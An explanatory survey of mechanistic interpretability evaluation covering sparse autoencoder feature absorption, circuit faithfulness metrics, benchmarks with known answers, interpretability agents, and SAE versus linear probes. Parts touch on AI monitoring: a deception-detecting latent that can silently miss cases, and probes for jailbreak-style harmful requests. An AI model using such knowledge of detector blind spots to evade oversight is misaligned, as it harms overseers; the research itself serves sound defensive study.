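In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085 fired on "short" instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer.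 Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, showing that latent 1085 had absorbed the feature.

Absorption improves an SAE's sparsity score. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with one latent for each feature has to use two latents for it, "short" and "starts with S". If the "short" latent's direction already includes "starts with S", the SAE can reconstruct the word just as accurately with that latent alone, provided the "starts with S" latent stays inactive.

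Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four orthogonal features. Feature A was present in 25% of the examples, and B, C and D in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made B occur only when A did, and the SAE learned a latent for A that fired only when B was absent, and a latent for B whose direction was A plus B. The correct dictionary would have an L0 of 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.40, while the learned one has an L0 of 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.35. Both reconstruct the data equally well, so ranking them by reconstruction and L0 would favor the wrong one. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the training loss whenever features form this kind of hierarchy.

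Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred in all. It was more common in sparser SAEs and in those with more latents. Their measurements cover only spelling, rely on thresholds the researchers chose by inspecting examples, and do not work in the model's last layers. They thought the true rate was probably higher, because they counted only cases in which the main latent did not activate at all and a single other latent took its place.

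This matters in practice for latents that people want to use as detectors. A latent that fires on many examples of deception could still fail to fire on some particular kind, and reading the examples on which it fires would never reveal the gap. The problem may be partly fixable, since Smith and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs, which use a modified training loss, had made substantial progress on absorption.

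### The same data, a different dictionary

The last premise is that training finds the best dictionary, or something close to it. If so, training twice should give much the same result. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

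They first had to pair each latent in one SAE with a partner in the other, because latents come in no particular order. They used an algorithm that finds the pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means identical directions, 0 means directions at right angles).

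SAEs with 32,768 latents on the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

The unshared latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. So a given training run probably misses many interpretable latents that another run would find. Each SAE could be capturing a different sample from a larger set of real features. Paulo and Belrose preferred to think of an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

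The overlap between latents learned from different seeds depends on the method. Earlier studies had found that over 90% of latents were shared between seeds, but they used smaller, standard ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity, so TopK SAEs were less reproducible despite their better reconstruction scores. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that SAEs can function well without their features being reproducible.

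### Scoring descriptions automatically

Reconstruction and sparsity do not show whether a latent means anything to a person. For that, researchers turned to language models. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and to check its own descriptions. Others soon applied their procedure to SAE latents. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and record where the latent fires.
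2. Show a language model some passages with the firing tokens marked, and ask for a short description of the pattern.
3. Give the description to a language model along with other text, and ask how strongly the latent should fire on each token, often on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The correlation is called the simulation score because the language model simulates the latent from its description. Bricken and colleagues used this method to confirm, on a larger scale, their annotator's finding that latents were easier to describe than neurons.

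Simulation is expensive because it requires a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) reasoned that knowing when a latent fires at all matters most, since it is inactive on almost all text. They introduced cheaper scores that require only yes-or-no answers. The table compares two of these with simulation. The costs are for scoring with the language model Llama 70B, and the last column gives the correlation with people's ratings of 81 descriptions.

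| Score | Question for the language model | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly does the latent fire on each token? | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Does the latent fire anywhere in this passage? | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Are the marked tokens the ones on which the latent fires? | $676 | 0.69 |

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. A description may name the right word but omit the context in which the latent fires. It can then score well on fuzzing, because the marked tokens look right, but badly on detection, because the word also occurs in many passages where the latent doesn't fire. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommended using more than one score. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes descriptions in a structured language, uses six scores.

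The choice of passages affects both the descriptions and their scores. When Paulo and colleagues showed the language model only the passages with the highest activations, it wrote narrow descriptions that failed on weaker activations, a problem that a test using only the highest activations would miss. When it saw passages from the whole range, its descriptions were sometimes too vague. In *Jumping Ahead*, the language model predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the description, so the score did not show whether the description held for new text. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices like these dominate the variation in scores.

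A meaningful latent can still get a low score. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model produce words to do with reputation. That effect would have been simple to describe, but the latent fired in contexts that were hard to summarise, and its detection score was only 0.6.

### Good scores for wrong descriptions

High scores can also mislead. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a sample of 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose GPT-4 descriptions had scored 0.8 or above. For each description, they had another language model list words or phrases that fitted it, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected text on which the neuron fired and checked whether it fitted the description.

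The neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the examples on which the neurons fired. One neuron described as responding to reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself". Across these 300 descriptions, the correlation between simulation score and accuracy was −0.1. The scores fell in a narrow range, which makes a strong correlation less likely, but a score above 0.8 still did not guarantee a good description.

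Huang and colleagues explained how this can happen with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score came from the five passages with the highest activations, which all contain "2000", and five chosen at random. The mistake can lower the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%, so a description that is wrong about half of what it covers will almost always get a perfect score.

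Gao and colleagues gave a similar example: a description that covered every use of "stop" scored well for a unit that fired only after phrases such as "don't stop". They expected the problem to get worse as SAEs grew and their latents became more specific. Detection and fuzzing reduce it by including more text on which the latent does not fire. But randomly chosen text rarely contains near misses like "2001", and Paulo and colleagues acknowledged that selecting such examples needed more work. Huang and colleagues studied neurons. SAE latents usually score higher than neurons, but that comparison relies on the same kind of score.

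### Averages over a dictionary

To compare whole SAEs, researchers usually score a random sample of latents and average the scores. Smith and colleagues described an SAE that would do very well on this measure but be almost useless. Most of its latents would each respond to one two-word pattern, which is easy to describe. The remaining latents, as many as there are numbers in the activation, would do the rest of the reconstruction and mean nothing to a reader.

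Suppose an SAE has 130,000 latents for two-word patterns, each scoring 1, and 4,000 uninterpretable latents, each scoring 0. The average score is 0.97. Suppose also that one pattern latent fires on a typical token, while each uninterpretable latent fires on half of all tokens. Then about 2,000 of the 2,001 latents active on a typical token are uninterpretable. This SAE's enormous L0 would reveal the problem, but a few dozen uninterpretable latents that fire constantly would barely affect L0 or the average score.

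Smith and colleagues proposed weighting each latent's score by how often it fires:

weighted score = (f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₘsₘ) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where f is the share of tokens on which a latent fires and s is its interpretability score. The constructed SAE drops from 0.97 to about 0.0005. In tests on real SAEs, the ordinary average showed no clear pattern, while the weighted average showed that most types became less interpretable as L0 rose.

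The team then changed the training penalty for JumpReLU SAEs to discourage latents from firing very often. This removed most of the high-frequency latents and made reconstruction slightly worse, while the weighted score tended to improve. The team, which had by then decided to give SAE research a lower priority, was unsure whether the SAEs were any better. Some of the removed latents might have represented something real that nobody yet understood, or the new penalty might have split each uninterpretable latent into several that fired less often and were just as hard to interpret.

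## Testing by intervention and on models with a known answer, 2022–2026

Reconstruction error and readable descriptions are indirect evidence about what a model computes. To try to get closer to ground truth, researchers have changed part of a model's computation and checked whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. They have also tested methods on models whose computation they already know, at least in part.

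### A circuit for indirect objects

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, can complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". It gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this ability to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In their account, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this information to reduce attention to "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

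Wang and colleagues' evidence came from two kinds of intervention. In an ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with something uninformative. Wang and colleagues used the component's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which still carries the information that a name comes next, but not which name. They didn't use zero because later parts of the model may depend on the component's usual output, so a zero can do unrelated damage. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies a component's output from one run into the other. If "Mary" is no longer the more probable answer when a head's output comes from a sentence about other people, that head was carrying information about the names.

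To judge the finished circuit, they measured the difference between the model's logits, or raw scores, for the right and wrong names. Let F(M) be the average difference for the whole model M, and F(C) the average for the circuit C, with the heads outside it ablated. They proposed three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the two still match after the same components K are removed from both, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every set K in the circuit.
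- Minimality: every component matters. For each component v, there is some set K such that removing v as well as K clearly changes the circuit's performance.

Completeness is needed because models can have redundant components. If a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if the researcher removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit can no longer produce the answer, while the model still can. Wang and colleagues found similar redundancy in GPT-2. When they ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over their function.

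The final circuit had a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. Every component made a difference of at least 1%. The circuit seemed complete when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly the model's full logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was less complete, but its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone.

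The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

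### How the ablation affects the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, varying three choices:

- whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them
- whether to fill in an average or the value from a single other sentence
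- whether to ablate at every token or only where the circuit's description allows it.

Depending on these choices, the circuit's faithfulness ranged from below 0%, where it scored the wrong name higher than the right one, to above 100%, where it scored the right name higher by a wider margin than the full model did. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections between heads at particular tokens, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those tokens, which is closer to the original claim, the median faithfulness was well over 100%.

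The result even depends on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average is about 98% of the model's. But the percentages for the individual prompts are 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. Results also varied widely across real prompts, so a circuit that matched the model on average could be far off on many individual sentences.

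Scores were higher when the subject's name came before the indirect object's in the sentence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2, regardless of the word order in the prompts used to find them. One circuit found on prompts with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three.

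Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to select which name. Setting activations to zero removes that information, so the circuit must also include the components that determine that the next word is a name. Neither choice is wrong, but a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher states which ablation was used.

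Even if researchers agreed on one method, they could still find several explanations for the same network. Méloux and colleagues searched many tiny logic networks for explanations, using the same criteria throughout. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. The search skipped larger circuits, so it probably missed some explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component.

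### Changing one fact about a city

An intervention can have the predicted effect and still be too broad. Suppose a researcher replaces a model's whole activation for "Paris" with its activation for "Tokyo". The model may then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but it may also complete "People in Paris speak" with "Japanese". Replacing only a feature that represents the continent should change the first answer and leave the second as "French".

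Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned these two demands into a test with five types of entity, including 3,552 cities. For each attribute, such as a city's continent, a method has to find a feature, and the test swaps that feature's value between entities:

Cause = share of swaps that change the target attribute to the new value

Iso = share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged

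score = (Cause + Iso) / 2

A swap that always changed everything would score 50%. These are the results for Llama 2 7B on entities that the methods had not seen in training:

| Method | How it finds a feature | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Swaps everything | 40.5 |
| Principal components | Finds the main directions of variation, then selects some with a classifier | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learns latents without labels, then selects some with a classifier | 48.6 |
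| Linear probe | Learns directions from attribute labels | 48.8 |
| Neuron mask | Learns which neurons to swap | 52.2 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Learns directions that produce the right answer when swapped | 56.5 |
| Multi-task DAS | As DAS, but also trains the swap to leave other attributes alone | 60.1 |

The methods trained on swaps did best, which is unsurprising because the test also uses swaps. The SAE was at a further disadvantage because it reconstructs activations imperfectly, while the other methods can convert an activation into features and back almost exactly.

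Nobody knows the highest score a perfect method could get, because the model may not store the attributes separately. All five supervised methods did poorly at separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude, but language and continent were easier to separate. Huang and colleagues took the difficult pairs as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge. The agreement between methods supports that reading, although the methods could also share a limitation.

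### A common benchmark

New methods usually came with their own tests, which made them hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore built *MIB*, a benchmark with one track for finding circuits and another for finding the intermediate variables a model uses. Its four main tasks cover indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The five models are GPT-2 small, three newer language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and a small model trained to contain a known circuit.

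The circuit track measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so a method cannot gain from a lucky choice of size. One score is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards finding the parts that help with the task. Another is the area between the curve and a perfect match, so zero is best. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, random circuits got 0.75 on this second score, and the best methods got 0.02 or 0.03. The best method overall used gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection at once.

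Patching each connection separately gives its exact effect, and this method had the best score on GPT-2 (0.02). But on the model with the known circuit, it ranked the true connections worse than random scores did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is a perfect ranking). Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was slow, which may partly explain the poor ranking. It also measures each connection alone, though removing several together can have a different effect. Finding a faithful circuit in one model did not mean the method could recover the true circuit in another.

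The variable track begins with a hypothesis about the steps the model takes. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 might store a variable for carrying the one. There is nothing to carry in 30 + 47. If a researcher copies the supposed carry variable from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. The table shows some results, averaged over layers:

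| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct answer, Gemma 2 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of the correct answer, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Carrying the one, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

The positions come from the science questions, and the city data from RAVEL. DAS generally did best, but it learns its directions by training on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. Mueller and colleagues treat it as a target for methods that learn without training on such swaps. The comparison between neurons and SAE latents is fairer, because the same training procedure chose which neurons or latents to swap. SAE latents did no better than neurons, which do not require training an SAE. This result covers two published sets of SAEs and variables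 the researchers had specified in advance.

A low score can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. On the carrying task, every method scored at chance for Gemma 2 2B, so that model may have no carry variable, or may not store it along fixed directions. High scores are also open to doubt. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether DAS can find directions that activate dormant pathways, which affect the output when someone intervenes but are not part of the model's normal computation. Defenders of DAS replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model.

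*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants improved on the first circuit results by combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects. On variables, more flexible, non-linear ways of extracting features produced large gains. As with larger probes, a control is needed to measure how much of these gains comes from the method itself.

### Programs compiled into transformers

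Researchers can plant a single secret in an ordinary language model, but to know a model's whole computation they generally have to build that computation themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One program calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, one layer marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the activations, so researchers know where every variable is and which component computes it.

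Unlike models produced by ordinary training, compiled models have mostly zero weights and no overlapping features. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a compression of the activations. The letter-counting model still worked when they reduced its 14 dimensions to 6. A model that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its activations no longer matched the original's. The compiled version stored each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed version apparently stored it as a value along a single dimension. After this training, the program no longer exactly described the model's computation. The researchers advised treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

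Even in an uncompressed model, what belongs in a circuit can depend on how connections are tested. In the letter-counting model, Miller and colleagues examined a connection that supplies the attention head with token positions, which are the same for every input. Patching in values from another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, but setting it to zero removes the positions and makes it seem essential. An earlier study had graded three automatic methods that relied on patching against an answer based on zeroing, and had marked all three down. When Miller and colleagues graded them against an answer based on patching, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three got perfect scores.

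In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) sought a compromise between compiled and trained models by training 86 small transformers, 85 to follow compiled programs and one to follow a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Before training, they assigned each step of the program to a component of the network. During training, they swapped values between two inputs in both the program and the network, and penalised differences between their outputs. An earlier method did the same but let unassigned components do part of the computation, so Gupta and colleagues also penalised any change in the network's output caused by swapping an unassigned component's value.

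Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until both kinds of swap had the intended effect on every held-out example. This establishes which components do which job on the task's inputs, but not how the network behaves on other inputs. The models' weights looked much more like those of an ordinary trained network than a compiled model's did. The models also let them settle a previously unclear comparison between two methods. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time if they make little difference, recovered the known circuits better than a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004).

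These networks are still tiny. The one trained on indirect-object identification has six layers with four attention heads each, while GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve heads each. Each network does a single task and has too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test SAEs. Later projects such as SynthSAEBench tried to fill this gap with artificial data.

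### Board games and labelled prompts

The relevant properties of a model's input may be fully known even when ordinary training produced the model. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used models trained to predict the next move in chess and Othello. The chess model learned from 16 million human games, and the Othello model from 20 million games of random legal moves. Both models receive only lists of moves, but a program can work out the exact board from those moves. The chess model makes a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the board from both models' activations, so the models very probably keep track of it.

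Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and checked their latents against statements such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, which gives 768 such statements. They also listed some strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned. They used two scores:

- Coverage: for each statement, find the latent that best predicts whether it is true, and average these best results. The measure of prediction, F1, combines how often the latent is right when it fires with how many of the true cases it catches.
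- Board reconstruction: find latents that are right at least 95% of the time about some statement, use them together to fill in the board, and compare the result with the real board in new games.

Feature splitting can lower the coverage score without lowering the board reconstruction score. Suppose two latents each fire on a different half of the positions with a knight on f3, and never fire otherwise. Either latent alone has an F1 of 0.67, which lowers coverage. Board reconstruction is still perfect for the knight on f3, because one of the two latents always fires when it is there.

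The test of these SAEs did not depend on reconstruction error or on a language model's judgement. Karvonen and colleagues also introduced a training method that did better than standard training on both the old and new scores, and about as well as Gated SAEs. But the list of statements came from the researchers. The exact board is ground truth about the game, not about the model, which might divide positions differently, so an SAE that found the model's own categories could score low. The models are also much narrower than language models, although they were trained in the usual way.

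*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) applies a similar idea to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The researchers generated the sentences, so they knew the names and their order in each one. They used these labels to compute a dictionary of features and compared SAEs with it. They tested whether the reconstructed activations were sufficient and necessary for the task, whether changing a few features could control the model's answer, and whether the descriptions of features matched their effects. The labels are exact and the model was trained in the ordinary way, but the dictionary is still an informed guess at the correct features. If it performs well, a good set of features for the task exists, so a worse result for an SAE cannot be explained by the model alone.

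The comparison exposed two faults in SAEs trained on the task. In occlusion, a stronger feature hides a weaker one that also affects the model's behavior. In over-splitting, the SAE breaks one simple feature into many small ones. Both faults also appeared in toy models, which suggests that they come from how SAEs learn and not from anything specific to GPT-2.

### Published analyses as the answer key

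AI agents can now run interpretability experiments, and an obvious way to grade them is to check whether they reach the same conclusions as human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with six published circuit analyses, including two of the indirect-object task. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of each circuit and tools for patching activations and seeing which tokens each head attended to. The agent had to explain what each component did, and Claude then grouped components with similar functions. GPT-5 matched the explanations to the published ones.

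The agent's answers agreed fairly well with the experts', but a simpler system that read a fixed set of results and chose no experiments did about as well. The grading also gave no credit for good research practice, such as testing a hypothesis on new sentences.

Some of the disagreements were not clearly the agent's mistakes. One published analysis described head 2.6 of Pythia 160M as a "previous token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Whether that justifies the label is a matter of judgement, so an agent could lose marks for a reasonable answer.

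Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit without giving it experimental results, it listed particular attention heads and their functions. Claude's memorisation would have been easy to miss, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used its own wording and still made mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of knowing the circuit too. On another task, Claude could guess much of the published explanation, apparently without remembering it.

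To test whether the agent was using its experiments at all, the researchers mixed the results with shuffled copies. The agent's accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled part exceeded 70%, then fell sharply, so memory cannot fully explain its accuracy. At lower noise levels, the agent may have relied on memory or may still have been able to detect the real pattern.

Haklay and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. They swapped the weights that determine where a head attends, and separately those that determine what it passes on, and used the average change in the predictions as the distance between the two heads. A good grouping should put heads with short distances together. They graded each grouping with a silhouette score, which for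 one head is

(b − a) / the larger of a and b

where a is the head's average distance to others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.2. Averaged over all heads, the results were:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
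| Indirect objects, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, though even the best score, 0.21, indicates loose groups. On four of the five tasks, the agent's groupings tended to score higher when they were closer to the published ones. On Pythia 160M there was almost no relationship.

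The measure does not need expert opinion for each new circuit, and memorising a paper's wording would not help an agent score well on it. But it grades only how the agent groups the heads, so wrong descriptions of the groups would not lower its score. Part of the evidence that the measure works is its agreement with the human analyses it is meant to replace. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept that leaves several of the problems they found unsolved.

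## Simple baselines win at detecting concepts, early 2025

Models whose internal workings are known are mostly small or artificial, so success on them may not carry over to ordinary language models. Another way to judge an interpretability method is to test whether it beats the simplest competing method on a downstream task, meaning one that can be defined and scored without reference to interpretability. In early 2025, two overlapping research teams did this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The task was detecting concepts, such as harmful intent in a request, and the main baseline was a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations.

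The researchers expected the linear probe to win on plentiful, clean data, because SAEs lose some information and learn without labels. They expected SAEs to help under harder conditions, such as small or messy training sets. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B, the main model in both studies, adjusts a weight for each of about 3,500 numbers, which is enough to fit accidental patterns in such data. If most of the harmful requests end in a full stop and most of the harmless ones in a question mark, the probe may partly learn punctuation. A classifier limited to a few latents is less able to fit such patterns. If each latent stands for one concept, the classifier should rely on the relevant concepts instead of accidental patterns, and so do better on new kinds of text.

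### 113 datasets and a practitioner's choice

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* The tasks ranged from easy ones, such as spotting a particular phrase, to hard ones, such as judging whether a headline had run on the front page. For each example, they took the model's activation at the last token. Their baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, including a small neural network. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on only those latents.

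They scored every classifier by AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

With several classifiers and 113 datasets, some SAE probe will beat the baselines somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who trains every available method, keeps the one with the best AUC on validation data, and only then sees the test result. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the options:

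value of SAE probes = test AUC of the method chosen with them available − test AUC of the method chosen without them

Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and then 0.87. A practitioner who chooses between them by validation score picks the SAE probe and scores 0.02 lower on the test than with logistic regression. If the SAE probe had scored below 0.90 in validation, the practitioner would have used logistic regression and avoided that loss.

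| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced | The practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probes no better than logistic regression on average |
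| Distribution shift | New kinds of test text for 8 tasks | SAE probes often worse than logistic regression |

The last two rows compare one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because validation data that is mislabeled or of the wrong kind would mislead the practitioner.

The procedure could be unfair to SAEs. Each extra probe adds a chance of picking a method that did well in validation by luck. With very few training examples, many methods also tied at a perfect score, and the researchers' rule then chose an SAE probe. They acknowledged the first problem, but the baselines still came out ahead when they compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline directly. The results were similar on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs, though they did not retest the distribution shift.

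The scarce-data test also reduced the number of positive and negative examples together, whereas someone monitoring a deployed model would probably have thousands of harmless examples and very few harmful ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied that situation with linear, SAE and attention-based probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026). With 1 to 10 positive examples of spam, using 1,750 negative examples instead of a balanced set raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045.

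### Why an earlier, more positive result faded

A few months before the paper, Kantamneni and Engels published a blog post, *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* Across about 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, they beat the baselines on over 40% of datasets. The post recommended SAE probes as a useful addition to a practitioner's tools, but a note now at the top withdraws that recommendation.

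One weakness of the post was that it counted wins. With little data, SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses, so they could win a respectable share of comparisons without doing better on average. The post also chose its SAE using test results, which a practitioner could not do. But it chose the best baseline the same way for the scarce-data comparison, so this did not simply favour SAEs. The paper also used different SAEs and numbers of latents, which makes it hard to attribute the reversal to one change.

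In a later post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they worked hard on a baseline. This happened even with their favourite application, using latents to find faults in datasets, where they found the same faults using logistic regression with more effort.

They also checked whether better SAEs made better probes. Across eight types of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024, probing improved slightly with newer types, but the trend was not statistically significant. SAEs had become better at reconstruction at a given sparsity over that period, but this led to little or no improvement in probing.

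### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a narrower test with the more practical goal of detecting requests for harmful help, including those that used jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safety training). They counted a request as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked.

The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set 1,014. Another 3,850 examples, used only for testing, came from different datasets and contained jailbreaks that the probes had never seen. Smith and colleagues also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in an alarming piece of text. The test set used other harmless tasks of this kind.

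A linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. Probes on a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on similar prompts but, contrary to the prediction, did worse than the linear probe on the new ones.

The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on the wrong data, ordinary text instead of the model's own conversations. Training them further on conversations closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs from scratch on conversations did about as well, and adding the probe's training prompts made no clear difference.

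Another experiment dropped the restriction to a few latents. The researchers trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation, and measured how much worse it did than a probe on the original activation:

| SAE | Loss on training prompts | Loss on similar prompts | Loss on new kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

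The information missing from the reconstruction hardly mattered for familiar prompts, but it did matter for unfamiliar ones. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 ranks about 50 in every 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, compared with 1 in 1,000 at 0.999.

Two features of the experiment favoured the linear probe. It scored 0.999, so SAEs could at most have tied it. The researchers had also used SAE latents to find and remove accidental formatting differences in the data before the comparison, which kept the linear probe from learning them. They thought they could have found these differences without SAEs, given more time.

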